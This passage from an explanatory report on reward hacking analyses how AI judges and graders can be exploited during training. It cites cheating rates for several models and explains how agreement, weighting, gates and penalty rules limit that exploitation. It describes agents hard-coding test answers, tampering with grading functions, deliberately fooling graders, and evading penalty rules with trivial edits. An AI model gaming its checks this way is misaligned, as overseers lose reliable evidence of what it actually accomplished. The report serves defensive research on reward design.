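Wang and colleagues then tested whether a language-model agent could tell from the training records when hacking began. The agent saw the tasks, rubrics, outputs and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compared early outputs with late ones, proposed a shortcut and counted how often that shortcut appeared. Its best version detected hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of the start were off by 20 steps on average. Most of the total error came from the slow-spreading format. Two monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six runs. Every run contained hacking, so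 the comparison doesn't measure the agent's false-alarm rate.

### How often current models exploit graders

The policy that produced 19 patterns in 174,760 responses is a poor guide to current agents. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes agents that hard-code answers to automated tests, attack the tests themselves and explicitly reason about how to fool the grader, so they don't have to find flaws by chance.

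Models differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in late 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report. The rate was 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. It was far higher for Grok 4.7 from SpaceXAI (50.9%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash from Google DeepMind (62.8%). Models from the same developer can also differ greatly, as Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon had a rate of 8.0%.

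Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which helps prevent models from training on them but makes the results harder to check. The company says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the conclusions. However, the transcript of *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter* mentions that Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, has also sat on the board of OpenAI, whose model came first.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks where an agent could skip verification steps, infer answers from nearby data or tamper with the functions that graded it. Gupta and Joshi report that exploit rates ranged from 0% to 22.3%, and that strengthening the graders reduced exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering task success. The rate therefore depends on the opportunities for exploits as well as the model.

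Neither test measures what a model would learn from a particular flawed judge. But a developer should expect higher exposure when training starts from a model that already cheats in half of such runs than from one that cheats in 1%. A low average rate doesn't prove that a model is safe, because exposure depends on how likely the model is to exploit one specific flaw.

### What a skipped check does

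VeriCUA and the Interactive Reward Agent both supplied rewards for training a policy, although Gupta and Joshi write that no training studies of agentic verification exist yet. Neither experiment tracked whether failures that the judge didn't check for became more common, so the consequences for judges that choose their own checks are inferred.

For such a judge, the false-positive rate on a particular flaw is one minus the chance of catching it. If nothing else leads the judge to reject the work, the exposure is

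$$E_f = N \times p_f \times \left(1 - P(\text{caught})\right)$$

and a check that the judge never runs sets $P(\text{caught})$ to zero.

Suppose five equally common flaws each require a different check, and the judge has time for only four. If it skips a random check each time, it accepts each flaw 20% of the time. If it always skips the same check, it always accepts one flaw and never accepts the others. The average false-positive rate is 20% either way. But if the policy produces each flaw in 1% of its 256 responses per step, the random judge gives each flaw an exposure of 0.5, while the predictable judge gives the unchecked flaw an exposure of 2.6. On a task where the judge accepts 25% of all attempts, training would discourage every flaw under the random judge but encourage the unchecked flaw under the predictable one. As that flaw spread, the predictable judge's average false-positive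 rate would climb towards 100%, even though the judge stayed the same.

A judge can cause this problem even if it skips a check only some of the time. VeriCUA's Judge looked beyond the recording on fewer than one attempt in twenty during policy training, so unless it chose those attempts well, it would have accepted most flaws that the screenshots didn't show. By the formula for expected advantage, training discourages a flaw only if the judge catches it in more than a share $1-m$ of attempts. Where 21% of attempts pass, as on the hard maths problems, the judge must catch the flaw more than 79% of the time. A judge that runs the right check every time, but loses 10% of cases to faulty checks and 10% of the rest to misreading, catches 81%. It could skip the check on only about one attempt in forty before training began to favour the flaw.

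An agent like the one in CHERRL might miss this kind of hacking. Self-praise and blessings appear in the text, but an agent that has learned to ignore scanned invoices may write the same confident report as one that read them. To find such flaws before training, researchers could save the final states of a sample of failed attempts, sort them by the check that would expose each failure, and measure how often the judge accepts each group. They would have to repeat this during training, because the first sample can't include failures that the policy only starts producing later.

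## Combining checks and limiting what the judge's score can do

A developer who can't remove every flaw from a judge can still make the flaws harder to exploit. They might reward work only if several checks agree, or give more weight to reliable checks. They can also limit how much the judge's score affects the reward.

### When two checks must agree

Suppose two checks each accept 10% of bad work, and work passes only if both accept it. If their errors are independent, they jointly accept 1% of bad work. If their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the joint rate is

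$$P(\text{both accept bad work}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the false-positive rate of each check. With $\rho = 0.5$ this gives 5.5%, so half of the improvement disappears.

Requiring both checks to pass also rejects more good work. If each check independently rejects 10% of good work, together they reject 19%. Youden's $J$ stays at 0.8, the same as for a single check, because the loss of sensitivity cancels the gain in specificity. When a check's false-positive and false-negative rates are equal, requiring agreement only exchanges false positives for false negatives.

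On hard tasks, requiring a second check is worth the extra wrong rejections. If only 10% of attempts are good, half of what a single check accepts is bad. Requiring two independent checks raises precision from 50% to 90%, but two checks with a correlation of 0.5 raise it only to 63%. If 90% of attempts are good, a single check already has 99% precision, and a second mostly adds wrong rejections.

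Researchers seldom report how strongly the errors of two checks correlate, but the counts from Setia and colleagues' two harm judges allow a rough estimate. The final-state judge missed 22% of the confirmed harms and the trace judge missed 40%. If their errors were independent, 9% of the harms would have been missed by both judges. The actual share was 14%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.26. These judges inspected different evidence, so two judges that read the same material would probably share more errors.

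Judges that choose their own checks can also miss the same flaws because they choose the same checks. The example judge from the detection product picks the right check 80% of the time and then catches the flaw 81% of the time, so it catches 65% of flaws overall. If two such judges choose independently, at least one of them catches 88% of flaws. If they always choose the same checks, that falls to 77%, and adding more judges that also choose those checks cannot raise it above 80%. Giving the second judge a different source of evidence would help more than adding a third judge that uses the same source.

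### Forward and backward checks: AgentV-RL

*AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a judge that checks maths solutions in two directions. The forward check starts with the problem and tests whether each step follows from the one before. The backward check starts with the final answer and works back to test whether the solution justifies it and meets all the problem's conditions. A solution with correct algebra that ignores one condition might pass the forward check and fail the backward one. In each direction, the model plans which steps to verify, works through them with up to three Python calls, and gives a verdict.

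One 4-billion-parameter model performs both roles. It first learned to imitate about 15,000 verifications with correct verdicts. Reinforcement learning on another 50,000 samples then gave it a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The value of a second check depends on the two directions making different mistakes, but this reward doesn't encourage that.

The rule that both checks must pass applies only when another model revises the solution. If either check finds an error, the judge suggests changes and the solver, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, tries again. On Gaokao2023, a set of Chinese exam problems, one round of revision raised accuracy from 37% to 75.6%, compared with 64.9% when the untrained Qwen3-4B gave the feedback. Only 1.8% of answers went from right to wrong. A wrong rejection does little harm here because the solver can keep its answer, but in training it would penalize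 a correct solution.

When choosing the best of several solutions, the system instead averages the confidence scores from the two checks, so a high forward score can compensate for a low backward one. With 128 solutions to each problem in the MATH500 benchmark, the trained judge picked a correct one on 79.0% of problems and the untrained model on 72.4%. Without Python, the trained judge still reached 77.4%, so most of the gain came from the procedure and the training. The judge made a median of zero Python calls when its verdict was wrong and one when it was right. Skipped calculations may explain some of the errors, or the judge may have done worse on problems where code doesn't help.

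Zhang and colleagues report that each direction of checking works well alone and that the two together work best. However, using both takes twice as many tokens, and sampling more verifications also improved selection. The experiment doesn't include a comparison with two forward checks, which would show whether the second direction matters or whether any second check would help as much. It also doesn't measure how often the two directions make the same mistake, and nobody trained a policy against the judge.

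A related experiment suggests that one model's judgements share most of their errors. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare successful and failed attempts at command-line tasks. It scored the successful attempt higher in 75.2% to 76.4% of pairs using any one of three criteria, and in 78.3% using all three. If the errors had been independent, a majority vote of three judgements, each right 76% of the time, would have been right 85% of the time. Repeating one evaluation 16 times raised accuracy only from 74.7% to 77.4%, while independent judgements would have reached well over 95%. These comparisons with independent judgements are approximate, because Kwok and colleagues average scores instead of counting votes.

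### Unanimous alarms at MagicSchool

Developers can also require repeated runs of a judge to agree before they reject work. MagicSchool, which makes AI products for schools, uses judges to flag faulty outputs for its analysts. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes how false alarms overwhelmed the review queue. MagicSchool responded by running a judge several times on each output and flagging the output only if the judge failed it every time. The company also tested the judges on invented examples of egregious failures to make sure they still caught serious problems.

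Unanimity is useful here because real faults are rare. Suppose 1% of outputs are faulty, and a judge flags 90% of those and 10% of the sound ones. Only 8% of its flags are correct. Requiring three independent runs to agree raises that to 88%. Repeated runs of one judge share many errors, so the real improvement would be smaller. MagicSchool also chose new judge models for some evaluators and rewrote the rubrics to reserve a failing verdict for clear, material failures. Any improvement therefore can't be credited to unanimity alone.

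The same rule would be too lenient as a training reward. In the example, only 73% of faulty outputs fail all three runs, so the other 27% would earn the reward. A company that monitors a finished product may accept some missed faults to save its analysts' time, but during training the policy learns from the faults the judge misses.

### Weighting unequal checks

When checks differ in accuracy, a simple vote wastes information. Suppose check $i$ gives the right verdict with probability $a_i$, on good and bad work alike, and the checks err independently. By Bayes' rule, an acceptance multiplies the odds that the work is good by $a_i/(1-a_i)$, and a rejection divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

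$$\ln\frac{P(\text{good} \mid v)}{P(\text{bad} \mid v)} = \ln\frac{\theta}{1-\theta} + \sum_i v_i w_i, \qquad w_i = \ln\frac{a_i}{1-a_i}$$

Here $\theta$ is the share of good work, and $v_i$ is +1 if check $i$ accepts the work and −1 if it rejects it. A check with an accuracy of 0.9 gets a weight of 2.20, one with 0.6 gets 0.41, and one no better than chance gets zero. One check with 90% accuracy therefore outweighs five 60% checks that give the opposite result, but not six. RewardAgent's formula gives every check the same weight.

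For many judges, one verdict is more reliable than the other, so acceptances and rejections need separate weights. For a lenient judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6, an acceptance should add $\ln(0.9/0.4) = 0.81$, while a rejection should subtract $\ln(0.6/0.1) = 1.79$, more than twice as much.

These weights are misleading when the checks share errors. Suppose half of all work is good, the 90% check accepts an attempt and six 60% checks reject it. The formula gives a 44% chance that the attempt is good. If the six checks always return the same verdict, they provide only as much evidence as one, and the correct figure is 86%. The weights also go out of date when the policy changes, as do the error rates in a pass-rate correction. A check that the policy has learned to fool keeps its weight of 2.20 until someone measures its accuracy again.

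Measuring the accuracy of verifiers (judges and reward models) normally requires labels. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) introduces Weaver, a system that estimates each verifier's weight with few or no labels. Weaver discards uninformative verifiers, puts the scores of the others on a common scale, and fits a statistical model that treats the true labels as unknown.

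A simplified case shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Let $c_i = 2a_i - 1$, and let $E_{ij}$ be the share of cases where verifiers $i$ and $j$ agree minus the share where they disagree. If their errors are independent, $E_{ij} = c_i c_j$, so three verifiers are enough to solve for each accuracy:

$$c_1^2 = \frac{E_{12}\,E_{13}}{E_{23}}$$

Suppose verifiers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of cases, 1 and 3 on 58%, and 2 and 3 on 56%. The values of $E$ are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12, so $c_1$ is 0.8 and verifier 1 is right 90% of the time. The same method gives 80% for verifier 2 and 60% for verifier 3.

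Now suppose that verifiers 2 and 3 are as accurate as before but share some errors, so they agree on 62% of cases instead of 56%. The formula then estimates verifier 1's accuracy at 78% and verifier 2's at 92%, even though verifier 1 is more accurate. Weaver's model is more elaborate than this example, but any method that infers accuracy from agreement depends on some assumption about shared errors.

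High agreement among judges is weak evidence that they are right. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), four frontier models graded magistrate-level legal writing. Removing any one judge hardly changed the ranking of the tested models (rank correlation of at least 0.976). *Magis-Bench* warns that all four judges could still reward verbosity or miss subtle legal errors, and recommends checking a sample against human grades.

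Running many verifiers on every answer also takes a lot of compute. A single 400-million-parameter model trained to predict Weaver's combined scores kept 98.7% of the accuracy gain and used 99.97% less compute. A verifier that small would be practical as a training reward, but a policy would then need to exploit the errors of only one model instead of a varied group.

### Panels of judges as a training reward

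Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested whether two judges provide a better reward than one. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical and science questions. Each judge read the whole rubric and gave each answer a single rating. They tested the medical training on the English part of HealthBench, where the model scored 0.257 before training. After training with a single judge, it scored between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on which of five judges they used.

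Their method, RaRE, first weights each judge by its confidence in its rating. It reads the probability $p_j(k)$ that judge $j$ assigns to each rating $k$ from 1 to 5, then computes the expected rating $E_j$ and a confidence $c_j$:

$$E_j = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,p_j(k), \qquad c_j = \frac{1}{1 + \text{Var}_j}$$

$\text{Var}_j$ is the variance of that distribution. If one judge puts all its probability on 4 and another splits it evenly between 1 and 5, their expected ratings are 4 and 3, and their confidences are 1 and 0.2. The weighted average is 3.83, compared with a plain average of 3.5. Unlike a log-odds weight, this weight depends on how certain the judge is, so a judge that is certain but wrong still gets a high weight.

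RaRE also drops attempts on which the judges disagree strongly, which in the medical runs meant by more than 1.2 points. It replaces the reward for such an attempt with the average reward of the other attempts in its group, so its advantage is zero. An output that fools only one judge then gets no credit, whereas a plain average of the judges' scores would still give it partial credit. But if only one judge notices a dangerous error, dropping the attempt also removes the penalty for it, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

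The table gives the HealthBench scores for the two pairs of judges they tested. Gemini doesn't return the probabilities that confidence weighting needs.

| Training reward | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Better judge of the pair, alone | 0.338 | 0.339 |
| Plain average | 0.307 | not reported |
| Plain average, disagreements dropped | 0.347 | 0.295 |
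| Confidence-weighted | not possible | 0.330 |
| Confidence-weighted, disagreements dropped | not possible | 0.364 |

Averaging two judges was worse than using the better one alone. For the pair where Liu and colleagues tested both parts of the method, removing confidence weighting lowered performance by 6.9 points out of 100, and removing the rule that drops cases where the judges disagree lowered it by 3.4. They nevertheless conclude that dropping disagreements matters most.

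The individual effects may not be reliable. Taking a plain average and dropping disagreements beat the best single judge for one pair but scored well below it for the other. In tests on 1,000 of the questions, dropping 5% of attempts gave a score of 0.330, dropping 2% gave 0.273 and dropping none gave 0.314. Removing so few attempts is unlikely to change the score this much, so the differences may partly come from variation between training runs. The reported intervals account only for the choice of test questions. The researchers also chose the 5% setting using questions from HealthBench itself.

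For science, Liu and colleagues trained each policy five times, set the disagreement threshold on separate validation questions and tested on the GPQA Diamond benchmark. RaRE scored 0.412 and the best single judge scored 0.406, a difference that isn't statistically significant. GPT-4o mini served as both a training judge and the HealthBench grader, but RaRE still ranked first when a model from another family regraded the answers, which further supports the medical gain.

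A panel also can't correct a preference that all its members share. On the 1,000-question subset, answers from the untrained policy averaged 1,610 characters. The paper reports answer lengths for four single judges, and training with any one of them raised the average to between 3,016 and 4,742 characters. If both judges reward length, they agree on the padded answer, so the drop rule keeps it.

### A cap and a gate: the tutoring agent

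A fixed program can limit the damage when the judge is wrong. In *Learning What to Change*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a tutoring agent that explains material and maintains a student's files, practice records and learner profile. The untrained agent often explained well but damaged the records. In one case, it wrote an accurate handout on conditional probability, then logged a learning event that changed the student's profile, although the student hadn't submitted any work. Of 180 attempts, a judge passed the content of 169, but 77 of those 169 broke a rule about the records or the order of work.

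The training reward combines two scores from a program with one from a judge:

$$R = (1 - C)\,(0.35\,T + 0.35\,P + 0.30\,J)$$

$T$ is the share of required tool effects that the agent achieved, such as saving the right file. $P$ is the share of workflow rules that it followed, such as reading a source before writing about it. $J$ is the judge's score for the teaching, based on saved files and tool results. All three lie between 0 and 1. The gate $C$ equals 1 if the agent commits a critical violation, such as editing a protected file or recording progress without evidence. The reward is then zero and the system doesn't call the judge, so persuasive writing can't make up for the violation.

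The program records the workspace before and after every tool call, so it also catches changes that the agent later reverses. It identifies which profile updates the software makes automatically so that it doesn't attribute them to the agent, because a gate that fires by mistake strongly discourages good work. The researchers leave attempts with technical errors out of training, whereas SAURON marks unresolved criteria as unmet.

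The 30% weight seems to limit the judge, but it does so only when the fixed checks give different scores to different attempts. Suppose four attempts pass all of them, and the judge scores the teaching at 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1 because the last attempt has fooled it. The rewards are 0.85, 0.85, 0.85 and 1. The group-normalised advantage of the last attempt is

$$\frac{1 - 0.8875}{0.065} = 1.73$$

Using the judge's scores as the whole reward gives exactly the same advantage. Wang and colleagues use a slightly different standard deviation, which gives 1.50 in both cases. The constant from the tied checks and the factor of 0.30 cancel, so a weight of 0.01 would also give 1.73. A judge's error cancels in the same way if it scores every response too high or too low by the same amount.

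The weight matters when the fixed checks give the attempts different scores. If the third and fourth attempts pass only half the fixed checks, the rewards are 0.85, 0.85, 0.50 and 0.65. The fourth attempt, which fooled the judge, then gets an advantage of −0.42.

Such ties probably become more common as training succeeds. In the tutoring experiment, the average reward rose from 0.557 in the first 20 updates to 0.984 in the last 20, so by the end nearly all attempts must have passed nearly all the fixed checks. The judge therefore has the most influence late in training, when the policy has had the longest to learn the judge's weaknesses. A developer could enforce the cap by normalising the fixed score and the judge's score separately before weighting them. In the example, the advantage would then be 0.30 × 1.73 = 0.52. Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

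The method raised the number of the agent's attempts that passed both the content judge's assessment and the program's checks from 92 to 145 out of 180, and it reduced failures of required checks on the records from 63 to 1. The share that passed the content assessment stayed at 93.9%, so almost all the improvement came from better handling of the records.

The agent learned when to leave records alone more readily than when to change them. On explanation tasks, which require it to preserve the profile, success rose from 13 to 30 out of 30. On diagnostic feedback, which can require an update after the agent has read the student's history, success stayed at 12 out of 30. Profile updates and scheduling each fell from 6 to 4 out of 6, though those samples are tiny. The study didn't ablate the reward's parts, so it doesn't show how much the gate, each program score, or the judge contributed.

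### Penalty-only checks: Lean4AgenticRL

A check that can only subtract from the reward gives the policy nothing to collect. Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, used such checks to protect a judge while training agents for software engineering and command-line work. A program tests the final result and gives an outcome reward $\alpha$ of 1 or −1. The system also divides each attempt into stages, such as reproducing a fault or verifying a fix, and gives each stage a reward $\beta$ of 1 if it met its goal and −1 if it didn't. Code decides whether a stage met its goal where it can, and a language-model judge decides the rest. For each step in a stage, the two rewards combine as

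$$r = \alpha + 0.5\,\beta \;\text{ if } \alpha = 1, \qquad r = \alpha + 0.2\,\beta \;\text{ if } \alpha = -1$$

A step in a successful attempt receives 1.5 or 0.5, and a step in a failed one receives −0.8 or −1.2. The judge therefore can't make a failed attempt score higher than a successful one. But the system uses stage rewards only in groups where no attempt passes or at least 75% do. In a group with no successes, the outcome rewards are identical, so the whole training signal comes from the stage rewards, even though they are small.

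The policy can exploit this with pointless actions. If a stage requires repeated attempts at a fix, for example, the agent can run the same test several times without changing anything, and the judge may accept that as persistence. Wang and colleagues therefore wrote rules that penalise a step if it:

- runs the same command for the third time in a row
- does nothing except wait or exit
- prints fixed text, either with a command or with a script
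- contains no action, unless it is the final step
- repeats a command within a stage when nothing has changed in between

A penalised step gets a reward of −1, or keeps its existing reward if that is lower. Following the rules earns nothing extra.

The researchers tested these penalties by training Qwen3.5-9B for 30 steps with and without them. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues, the model solved 44.0% before training, 49.4% after training without the penalties and 56.0% with them. The model trained without the penalties repeated commands 66.8% more often than before training, while the one trained with them almost stopped doing so. This is the most direct evidence for any of the limits discussed here, because only the penalties differed between the two runs. The paper doesn't separately test the limit on stage rewards.

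The penalties are also weaker in groups where every attempt fails. Suppose eight attempts each take two steps in a stage, and the judge wrongly verifies the stage in one attempt, where one step was useful and the other was a pointless repeat. Without the penalty, both steps in that attempt earn −0.8, the other 14 earn −1.2, and the repeat gets an advantage of +2.65. The penalty lowers the repeat's reward to −1, but that is still above the group's average, so its advantage is still +1.54. To discourage the repeat, the penalty would have to lower its reward below the average.

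Wang and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.1 review 5,912 stage rewards from the judge, and it considered 4.84% of them wrong. The most common cause was that the judge had received only part of a long record. A judge with an error rate below 5% can still have flaws that a policy learns to exploit within 30 steps.

Penalties can also reduce simpler problems, such as overly long answers. When Liu and colleagues added a length penalty to training with GPT-4o mini as the only judge, the average answer shrank from 3,869 characters to 1,815, and the score on the 1,000-question subset rose from 0.296 to 0.314. That test cut answers off after 1,024 tokens, so it may have favoured shorter ones.

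A list of penalties covers only the tricks its designers thought of. An agent could avoid the rule against repeated commands by editing a comment between two test runs, or the rule against printing fixed text by printing the time. When a rule blocked the first pattern, the policies trained with planted patterns soon switched to another.
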